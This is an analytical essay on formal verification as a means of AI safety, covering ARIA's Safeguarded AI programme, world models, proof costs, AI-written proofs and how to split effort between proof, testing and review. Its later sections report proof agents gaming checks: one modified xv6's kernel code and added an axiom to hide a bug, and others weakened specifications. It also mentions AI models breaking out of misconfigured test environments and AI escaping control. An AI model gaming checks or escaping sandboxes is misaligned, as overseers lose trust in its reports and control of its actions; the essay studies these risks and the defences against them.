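Fetzer's premises were about computers. If an AI system acts on the world, people also need premises about whatever it acts on. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers state these premises mathematically. Their framework has three components: a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

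The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme on this idea, and Dalrymple directed it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a proof certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

For example, an AI controller opens and closes the valve that fills a water tank 10 metres deep. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 1 metre a minute while the valve is open and doesn't rise while it is closed. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. A simple program reads the level once a minute and keeps the valve shut whenever the water is above 8 metres. If a reading is 8 metres or below, the level can reach at most 9 metres by the next reading. If it is above 8, the valve stays shut and the level can't rise. So if the level starts at 9 metres or below, it never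 goes above 9.

The proof holds however the AI chooses its actions, even if the AI is a network that nobody understands, because the program overrides any attempt to open the valve when the water is too high. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of the ARIA programme's aims, describes a similar design in which the certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The guarantee can also be weaker than "never". Ammann mentions, for example, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

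Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's paper *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They argued that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also hard to find but easy to check, so people could ask an AI they don't trust for a program and a proof, and run the program only if the proof passes. Tegmark and Omohundro imagined hardware that would refuse to run code without a proof.

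Their argument is strong as far as the model is accurate. No agent, however intelligent, can find a string that a correct filter mishandles. But "provably impossible" means impossible according to the model, and a clever agent would look for actions the model leaves out. In the tank example, it might ask a technician to replace the pump with a bigger one.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

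In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubted that anyone could build world models for the threats that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules for deriving the effects of, say, a new virus on a human body. Even with complete rules, a proof about a particular body or city would need data on its initial state, which nobody can measure in enough detail. He expected proofs about rough approximations over short periods at best.

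Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete account of the laws behind everyday events, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything outside extreme conditions such as black holes. He added that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. The first point doesn't answer Dickson's worry, because even if the laws are complete, nobody has worked out from them alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use approximations that they have checked by experiment and that apply only under certain conditions, so a proof based on them is no more certain than the experiments.

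Omohundro's point about engineering is better, because a world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that might happen. It can also include things that never happen. The theorem about the tank needs only an upper limit on the flow. If the engineers doubt their figure of 1 metre a minute, they can assume 2 and use the same reasoning to prove that the water never rises above 10 metres. ARIA's researchers aim for this kind of model, one that "soundly over-approximates" its subject.

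But someone who allowed for any possible flow would have to keep the valve permanently shut, which is as useless as a filter that denies every request. The guaranteed safe approach therefore depends on finding limits that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to permit useful actions. People can often find such limits for tanks, power supplies and aircraft, but nobody has suggested a comparable limit on what a reader might do after a conversation with a chatbot.

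How precisely the initial state must be measured also depends on the system. For the tank, one reading of the level is enough. In a system where small errors grow, the prediction can soon become useless. If the error doubles every day, an initial error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 20 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days. A proof about such a system may therefore give assurance for a week but none after a month.

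Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis, favours formal methods as engineering tools but doubts that they can guarantee safety in the physical world, because the guarantee holds only for the model of that world.

The same difficulty arises in software, even when no physics is involved. A developer can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof has to describe only that program. To prove that the program is harmless to others, the developer would have to describe everything it might affect. For example, an agent could send ordinary-looking queries to a permitted host and trigger an unknown fault in the host's database. No proof about the agent's sandbox could rule this out, because nobody has a model of the database that includes the fault.

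The proof about the filter raises the owner's confidence less when the claim is broader. She put the probability that the specification covers the claim that no request reaches an unlisted host at 0.8, and the proof raised her confidence in that claim from 0.5 to 0.86. For the claim that the agent harms nobody, she might put the probability that the same specification covers everything relevant at only 0.3, because the agent can do harm through listed hosts. If her other figures stay the same, the proof raises her confidence in this broader claim from 0.5 to about 0.63.

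Dickson's objections are strongest against replacing informal methods with proof for claims about the physical world, where a trial in the real environment does not need a complete model. They are weaker against adding a proof to such trials. A rough model of a power grid may still reveal a dangerous sequence of commands that no trial included. Such a model can add assurance without providing the strong guarantees that Dickson argued against.

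The world model can also be checked while the system runs. Ammann proposes monitors that compare observations with the model and report anything that doesn't fit. If the water in the tank rose by 1.5 metres in a minute, the operators would know that their assumed limit of 1 metre was wrong, possibly before the tank overflowed. Monitoring is an informal method, and it tests the premise that the proof depends on.

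### What red-teaming leaves open

Omohundro also argued against relying on informal methods, because red-teaming, like any testing, can't show that no flaws remain, and a much stronger adversary may find what the red team missed. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, gave a similar reason for wanting proofs. He expected empirical testing to be too unreliable for certification because AI systems may exploit situations beyond human experience. His cautionary example was Go programs that play far better than any human yet have surprising weaknesses.

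Dalrymple also wrote that benchmarks depend on statistical assumptions that are sound only for infinite test sets. That is too strong, since the filter's owner used a finite number of tests to get an upper limit on the filter's failure rate. But the limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a capable adversary will choose inputs that differ from the tests.

Omohundro's argument supports proof over informal methods for claims about code with a known range of inputs, and so does the earlier calculation for an adversary. The argument is less convincing for the whole system, because nobody can prove that a list of assumptions is complete either, and red-teaming is one of the few ways to find the missing ones. In evaluations disclosed in July 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems from test environments that people had misconfigured. A proof that assumed the configuration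 was correct would not have prevented these break-ins.

Omohundro wanted software, cryptography and hardware that AI systems couldn't break, which is a narrower aim than verifying an AI's behaviour. He accepted that an AI which hid and gathered resources elsewhere would be a huge problem. His long-term designs would require all AIs to operate on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the most dangerous. So even a flawless proof about one system, or one country's systems, wouldn't establish what an AI could do outside them.

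### When a proof would be necessary

These arguments mostly support the view that proof helps. The bold line in MIRI's 2013 post, that a system without a proof "definitely won't work", implies the stronger view that proof is necessary. For that to be true, both terms in the formula for the probability of n uses without a failure, p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n, would have to be close to zero for a system without a proof.

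The second term is close to zero if an imperfect system is almost bound to fail in use. A system that fails at a rate of one in a million uses has a 37% chance of getting through a million uses without failing, and about a 0.005% chance of getting through ten million. An adversary who can find any flaw reduces the chance to zero. So this half of the slogan is reasonable for systems that face capable attackers or are used long enough, but wrong for many others.

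The first term, p, is close to zero only if people almost never build a perfect system without proving it. Proving a program doesn't change it, so code with a sound proof was just as correct before the proof was finished. The slogan must therefore mean that code written without a proof in mind is hardly ever correct. That is plausible for an operating system with millions of lines, but not for a twenty-line function. Csmith found no bugs even in GCC's front end, which was unproved. Sometimes the owner needs neither the proof nor the code. For example, if her agent doesn't need the network, she can run it on a machine with no network connection.

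Even if p and the second term are both close to zero, "definitely won't work" is a fair description only when the first failure does irreversible damage, as it might with a superintelligent AI that has the wrong goals. Ordinary software fails constantly but still works in the sense most people care about, because somebody fixes it.

The slogan comes closest to being true for an AI that rewrites itself many times, a case Yudkowsky described. Even if careful testing cut the risk of a fatal flaw to 0.1% per rewrite, and these risks were independent, the AI would have only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rewrites without one. If each rewrite came with a sound proof of the same property, the remaining doubt would mostly be about whether that property was the right one, and that doubt would not grow with each rewrite.

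But this works only if somebody can state the right property. If nobody can define what a safe successor is, the arithmetic still applies even if a developer proves something else, and the system with a proof is about as likely to fail as the one without. Under those conditions, the slogan is a reason not to build the system, and it doesn't support any particular proof on offer.

A more defensible version of the claim is about assurance rather than actual safety, since a system may be safe even though nobody has good grounds for thinking so. If an agent recognises every test, for example, assurance has to come from something other than testing it. A proof about the sandbox could provide it because the proof holds for any agent. Monitoring the agent in real use or limiting what it can reach could also provide assurance, so proof isn't the only option even here.

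Dalrymple accepted in 2023 that formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible. He hoped instead to use such an AI to write specifications for ambitious tasks and then find solutions that people could certify.

### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

The original plan for ARIA's programme, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could control systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, says the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the AI itself and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. On its programme page, ARIA adds that events had disproved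 the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

These reasons concern politics and timing, so the change doesn't show that world models are unworkable. But it reveals a limit of any proof about a single system, because a gatekeeper protects the public only from AI that people run behind it. Once others can run similar models without a gatekeeper, it makes sense to strengthen the things those models might attack.

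ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published in May, offered £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, written largely with the help of AI. The case for optimism is based on "pure cyber" attacks, in which an attacker only sends data to a machine. If developers can specify every permitted behaviour and prove that the code does nothing else, such an attacker has "nothing left" to find, according to the call.

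A footnote in the call excludes social engineering (tricking people), misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from this claim. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave more than half of that cost, and some attackers would presumably switch methods. Two of the sandbox's problems, the confusion about the @ sign and the redirect, fall within pure cyber, and a proof that included the network library could cover both. Installing a second tool by mistake is a misconfiguration, which the claim excludes.

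The proof in one of the call's example projects would still rely on parts of the system that it doesn't verify. The project would verify the software that decides which devices may connect to which over WireGuard, a protocol for private encrypted networks. The proof would establish that only authorised devices can learn about and reach the others, including after an administrator revokes a device's access. It would assume that the encryption protocol works and that whoever issues identities can be trusted. If the issuer gave an impostor a valid identity, the software would let the impostor in, and the proof would still hold.

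ARIA also wants to extend proofs downwards, from source code to the compiled program, the processor's instructions and eventually the circuit design. Each step removes a layer in which attackers could operate and makes one of Fetzer's premises provable. The last proof would still be about a description of a chip rather than the physical chip. ARIA notes that even the behaviour of a processor's instructions is usually described only in hundreds of pages of prose, whose ambiguities come to light when two implementations behave differently.

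The organisers don't expect proofs to be enough. They warn that a specification or a description of possible attacks may be incomplete, and that trusted components may rest on assumptions that fail in use. They therefore planned to hire an independent red team for £2–3 million. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, the red team has one week to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. The red team can watch the work from the start. Teams must also publish their specifications and proofs, which lets outsiders look for mistakes that a proof checker can't catch.

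This combines proof with informal methods and could produce evidence that the older projects never collected. If the red team broke, for example, five of 30 verified components and recorded whether each fault lay in the specification, an assumption or a tool, assessors would have better evidence than Rushby's personal estimates. To learn how much the proofs contributed, ARIA would also need the same team to spend the same length of time attacking similar components without proofs, a comparison the call doesn't require.

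In August 2026 ARIA moved the wider research area, Mathematics for Safe AI, into a new one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a note on the page for Dalrymple's original document, the area's remit continues in full and no active funding changed. The programme later funded eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

### Keystone

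Keystone, a project funded through the call, concerns the software that runs language models for customers. Donaldson, a member of the team from Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, argues that this software has become critical infrastructure because so many people and businesses now depend on it. An attacker might make it stop responding, or one customer's text might leak to another whose requests run on the same graphics processor.

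Unlike most large systems, this one has a clean specification. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes its next token from its weights and the tokens so far, using a well-defined mathematical function that can be written out in a few pages. The software that computes this function quickly for thousands of customers is far more complicated. It stores intermediate results in scattered blocks of memory, reuses earlier work when two requests begin with the same text, and adds new requests to a batch while others are still running. Keystone's task is to prove that the software still computes the function despite these shortcuts.

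This proof doesn't require a definition of an honest or harmless answer. It would also establish part of what customers want to know about privacy. If each output depends only on the weights and the customer's own tokens, a memory mix-up can't put another customer's text in it.

Other properties would need separate specifications. A theorem about correct outputs wouldn't rule out an attack that shuts the service down, because a server that never replies never returns a wrong token. Reusing earlier computation makes some replies faster, so a customer who noticed an unusually quick reply might infer that someone else had recently sent the same text. The function doesn't include timing, so a proof about it can't rule out this leak. The team will also have to decide how much rounding error to allow.

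A clean specification makes testing easier too. Fuzzing and proof both need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which Donaldson sees as the link between them. A tester can write a slow, simple version of the function and compare its outputs with the fast software's on millions of prompts. That would find most ordinary mistakes without a proof. A proof should help more with faults that appear only when particular requests arrive in a particular order, because there are an enormous number of possible orders and an attacker can try to cause a bad one.

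The project began recently, so we don't yet know how much of this a small team can prove. If it succeeds, an operator will have good reason to believe that the server faithfully runs the model it was given. But the server would just as faithfully run a model that tries to break out of its sandbox, so the filter, the firewall and the people who configure them would still have to stop that model.

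## Dividing effort between proof, testing and review

The sandbox's owner has one budget for the filter, the firewall and the people who configure them, so she has to compare combinations of checks that cost the same. For decades, testing and review were usually the better use of the money because proofs were so expensive.

### The price of the older proofs

Donaldson gives the sizes of two of the best-known proofs. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its whole proof development is about 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages by Trustworthy Systems' count. CompCert has about 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of proof, more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts the effort at six person-years for CompCert's proof and 20 for seL4's. In 20 person-years, reviewers could have spent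 about half a working day on each line of seL4's C code.

Larger programs cost disproportionately more. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs in which the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement. A Strange Attractor combines this with evidence that specifications grow in proportion to code. If a program of L lines took P person-years to prove, one of n lines would take about

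P × (n / L)².

The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. If effort grows with the square of a program's length, a 100,000-line program would take 2,000 person-years and a 200-line filter about two days. The essay warns that this estimate relies on a single project and leaves out the work of writing the specification, and the figure for the filter extrapolates far below seL4's size. If the rule is even roughly right, dividing a program greatly reduces the work. Ten parts of 1,000 lines would take two person-years instead of 20, provided that the parts have simple interfaces. But members of the seL4 project found that the interfaces between parts of a proof are "rarely small or stable".

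### Keeping a proof after the code changes

After a code change, a test suite usually still works and a machine can rerun it overnight, but a proof may need new work. When seL4's developers added a feature called reply capabilities, they had to change many existing proofs, and re-verification took about a person-year. Most changes took less effort. Huang and colleagues report that verifying one large new feature of seL4 took less than 10% of the initial effort. The iFACTS team's first verification run took three hours, but re-verifying small changes took seconds.

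Some proofs also break when nothing relevant has changed. In verifiers such as Dafny, programmers annotate the code, and the tool turns the annotations into logical conditions for an automatic solver. The solver uses rules of thumb to choose which facts to try. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can change its search enough that a proof that used to succeed runs out of time. Such a failure doesn't show that the code is wrong, and it gives the programmer little idea what to change. The Amazon engineers whose releases were delayed reported that the problem grew with the size of their code.

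This brittleness uses up hours that could go to testing and tempts people to skip the troublesome proofs, as Cryspen did with the slow ones in libcrux, but it doesn't weaken a completed proof.

### What AI has changed

Donaldson is optimistic about AI-written proofs partly because, with a model's help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a language he had never used.

Benchmark results support him, with qualifications. VeruSAGE-Bench contains 849 proof tasks from projects that use Verus, a verifier for Rust. *SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of them at an average cost of $13.65. But those tasks include the lemmas (intermediate results) that the original developers had already found. Proving one short function correct, which checks that a list is in order and that no number occurs more than twice, depends on 17 of these lemmas.

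Silva and colleagues removed the lemmas step by step. With a budget of $5 per attempt, the strongest agent proved 52 of 60 sampled targets with no lemmas supplied, but it could reliably (more than half the time) solve only 35% of all the intermediate levels. This figure is low mainly because a few very long proofs account for most of the levels.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Vero*. They rewrote parts of 43 real software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications, and asked agents to write the code as well as the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and there were ten that no agent completed. Agents sometimes avoided a difficult algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specifications. This makes the proof easier, but the program may be slower if the specifications don't include speed requirements.

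An agent that fails to finish a proof uses up time and money but doesn't mislead anyone, because the checker rejects incomplete proofs. These benchmarks are therefore better evidence of how much time and money proofs take than of how far to trust a finished proof.

In the largest recent example, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students use, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The main theorem covers console output. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors, whatever the processor cores, the disk and the power supply do in the meantime. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

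| System | Lines of program | Lines of proof development | Proof lines per program line | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5 | 6 person-years |
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1,600,000 | 240 | 102 days, two authors |

If both authors worked full time, they spent 10 to 15 minutes per line of xv6, not counting the cost of the models. The square rule predicts about nine person-years for a program of this size, so the speed-up may be tenfold or more. A Strange Attractor had considered a speed-up of three to ten times most plausible over the next few years. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ. The xv6 theorem covers several processor cores and the boot code, which the original seL4 proof didn't, but it doesn't establish that one process can't read another's secrets.

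Much of the human work moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents were poor at inventing abstractions, and several times an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Each time, the researchers realised that they hadn't fully understood the problem, threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal.

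Agents also greatly reduced the work of repairing proofs. The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled xv6 program, which change with any edit to the source. After each edit, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Donaldson thinks agents could deal with brittle solvers in the same way, since the work is tedious but well defined.

Proof still costs more than ordinary coding. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixed real problems in existing software. An agent without formal tools read about 200,000 tokens per attempt, while one that also had to write a specification and a proof read about 438,000. For routine code, a reasonable alternative is to spend the same money running the ordinary agent twice and investigate wherever the two repairs behave differently, although the agent may misunderstand the problem in the same way both times.

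### When a model writes the specification too

Donaldson points out that a model's mistakes in a proof can at worst waste time and resources, as long as the checker works. This does not apply to mistakes in the specification.

One specification in Ye and colleagues' benchmark requires that creating a bank account that doesn't yet exist gives it a balance of zero. A program that deletes everyone else's account whenever it opens a new one would satisfy this. So would a program that reports that every account already exists, because the condition would then never apply. Ye and colleagues guard against this by constraining each function with several specifications. A model that writes its own specifications doesn't have to do this unless somebody requires it.

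An agent can also get a proof past the checker by changing the code, axioms or specification that the proof depends on. One agent working on xv6 missed a bug, then modified the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the problem. When specifications and proofs shared a file, agents often weakened a specification to make its proof easier. In Lean, a programmer can make a function run different code from the code that the proof describes.

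These tricks are fairly easy to block. Silva and colleagues reject any submission that changes the program or weakens the specification. Ye and colleagues copy only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean project and reject unapproved axioms. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put specifications and proofs in separate files, and an automatic check lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

A specification that is wrong from the start is harder to detect. At one stage, the xv6 crash-recovery theorem was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a project document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was complete.

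Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduce the amount that people must read by proving one short statement about the whole system. The specifications of individual functions are then only steps in its proof, which fails if two of them don't fit together. The xv6 proof would fill about 28,000 pages if printed at the same density as seL4's, so nobody could review it.

Not every project has such a short final statement. *EconCSLib* (2026) contains 986,391 lines of Lean that formalise 24 research papers in economics and computation, four of them only partly. The logged model use would have cost about $16,400 at list prices. Lean has checked the proofs, but people have only occasionally used the project's tool for checking that the formal statements match the papers. As proofs become cheaper to produce, reading the statements becomes a larger share of the remaining work, and it is the easiest part to postpone.

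If one model writes the filter and its specification, it may misread the @ sign in both. The proof then shows only that the filter matches the specification. The owner should have someone else, or at least a different model, write the specification from her claim without seeing the code.

### An order of work

The cheap steps should come early, because they can show that an expensive one isn't worth taking.

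1. State the claim so that an observer could tell if it failed. The owner's claim is that no request reaches an unlisted host in a million uses. She should also write down who chooses the requests. Ordinary requests and a short period of use favour testing, while a capable adversary or a long period favours proof. If the claim is that the agent gives honest answers, nobody can write the specification, and the money should go to red-teaming.

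2. Choose a property that is close to the claim and much simpler to state than the code. For the filter, this could be that the host it approves is always the one the network library connects to, which would cover the @ sign. If the theorem holds for every possible list, editing the list won't require a new proof. A second property, that the filter allows every valid request to a listed host, rules out a filter that denies everything. A few ordinary tests would also expose such a filter.

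3. List the assumptions, and decide whether to prove, test or monitor each one. Huang and colleagues found that 22 of the 32 project teams they surveyed depended on unverified elements. The owner could extend the proof to the network library, test how it handles redirects and monitor changes to the list. Finding assumptions that nobody has listed is a job for reviewers and red-teamers.

4. Check that the proof runs and covers the deployed code. The owner can rerun it, list its axioms, plant a bug and confirm that the verified version is the one in use. This is mechanical and cheap. If the proof is about source code, she also needs tests of the compiled program.

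5. Test the specification, using both methods. She can run it on known examples, try to prove consequences that ought to follow, and look for a useless program that satisfies it. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run it and see that it does. A second reader is also worth paying for, since manual inspection found three errors in the specification of Ironclad, a set of verified network applications.

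6. Test outside the verification boundary. The seL4 team runs hundreds of tests for every code change. These cover hardware interfaces, unverified configurations and whether the specification describes what the developers wanted. By the team's own account, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, but every class of unverified code in the kernel has had small defects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich similarly test their trusted model of the processor by running short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, then checking that the model allows each result.

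7. Check again after changes. A change to the filter calls for a new run of the proof, and a change to the network library calls for new tests of the connection between them. If the owner replaces the language model, the theorem about the filter still holds because it never depended on the agent, but her tests of the agent's behaviour are out of date.

### Allocating two days

The owner's confidence of 0.856 combined her starting probability of 0.5 with her probabilities that the specification covers the claim, that the assumptions hold and that the proof is sound:

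confidence = 0.5 + 0.5 × specification × assumptions × soundness.

The table shows the effect of improving one probability at a time. The last column gives her confidence if she could remove that doubt entirely.

| Part of the argument | Improvement | New confidence | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Assumptions | 0.9 to 0.98 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
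| Soundness | 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

Making the proof checker ten times less likely to be wrong barely reduces the total doubt, because its 1% chance of error is only a small part of it. A second proof checker is worth running if it's free, but the owner shouldn't pay for one before somebody else has read the specification. An owner who suspects the supplier of exploiting the checker would start with a much lower probability that the checker is sound, which could change the order of these priorities.

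To compare what each method achieves in the same amount of time, suppose that each of these takes one day: writing a specification and its proof, raising the probability that the specification is correct from 0.8 to 0.95, and running a million recorded requests through the finished sandbox. The table shows her confidence that the sandbox will handle a million uses without a failure, assuming the least favourable failure rate.

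| How she spends two days | Ordinary requests | Adversary who knows any flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Two days of tests | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| A proof, then work on its specification | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A proof and a day of tests | 0.96 | 0.86 |

For ordinary requests, she should spend one day on each method, because the tests also check the proof's assumptions. Against an adversary, random tests add nothing in the worst case, so she should spend the second day on the specification.

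The last column still gives the assumptions a probability of 0.9, which is probably too high if a capable agent is attacking them. At 0.5, the proof alone gives 0.70. Work on the specification raises that only to 0.74. If a day's work restored the assumptions to 0.9, perhaps by locking the list and blocking redirects, the result would rise to 0.86. These figures are all illustrative, but she can redo the sums with her own in a few minutes, and can often use the results to decide which doubt to work on next.

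### When a proof displaces other checks

A proof could lower assurance if people stopped doing other useful checks because of it. The proof in the example removes about 71% of the owner's doubt, however much she starts with. If she gives up checks that would have removed more than that, she ends up with more doubt than if she had kept them and done without the proof. A million tests of the finished sandbox remove about 66% in the worst case, so replacing them with the proof slightly increases assurance. Replacing nineteen million tests, which would remove about 97%, would seriously reduce it.

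She could also end up worse off if the proof leads her to take bigger risks. The proof cuts the chance that the sandbox is imperfect from 0.5 to 0.144, a factor of about 3.5. If she gives the agent access to data worth ten times as much because the sandbox is called "verified", her expected loss nearly triples.

There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Developers of the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport did no unit testing, because they had put most of their effort into the specification and the proof. Huang and colleagues mention no resulting failure and count the shuttle among the successes. Skipping unit tests may have been sensible, since they mostly compare pieces of code with their specifications, which the proof had already done.

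The conference system CoCon is a more worrying case. Its proof covered the confidentiality of papers and reviews, but during its second conference somebody found a bug in the unverified web interface that made privacy violations possible. Much of the work on that interface took place while the system was in use. More testing there might have caught the bug, but an unverified system could have had the same bug, and there is no evidence that the team tested less because it had a proof.

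The libcrux status page listed modules as verified even though the build didn't check their proofs. This is evidence that a "verified" label can mislead customers, but it doesn't show how many customers dropped their own tests as a result. The seL4 team, which has one of the strongest proofs, still tests every change.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by planting faults outside the verification boundary of several programs, telling half the reviewers that the core has a proof, and comparing how many faults each group finds. The tester who hid lean-zip's theorems from an AI agent was worried about this effect, but he didn't run the same search with the theorems visible. No study discussed here has made that comparison, with people or with models.

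The owner can limit the risk by deciding in advance which checks the proof replaces. Huang and colleagues conclude that formal verification considerably reduces the cost of testing, and some of that saving is justified. Once she has confirmed that the proof applies to the deployed version, she can drop tests that only compare the filter with the same specification, since they add almost nothing to her confidence. She should keep the tests that record where connections actually go, because they are her best chance of finding out that the specification or an assumption is wrong.
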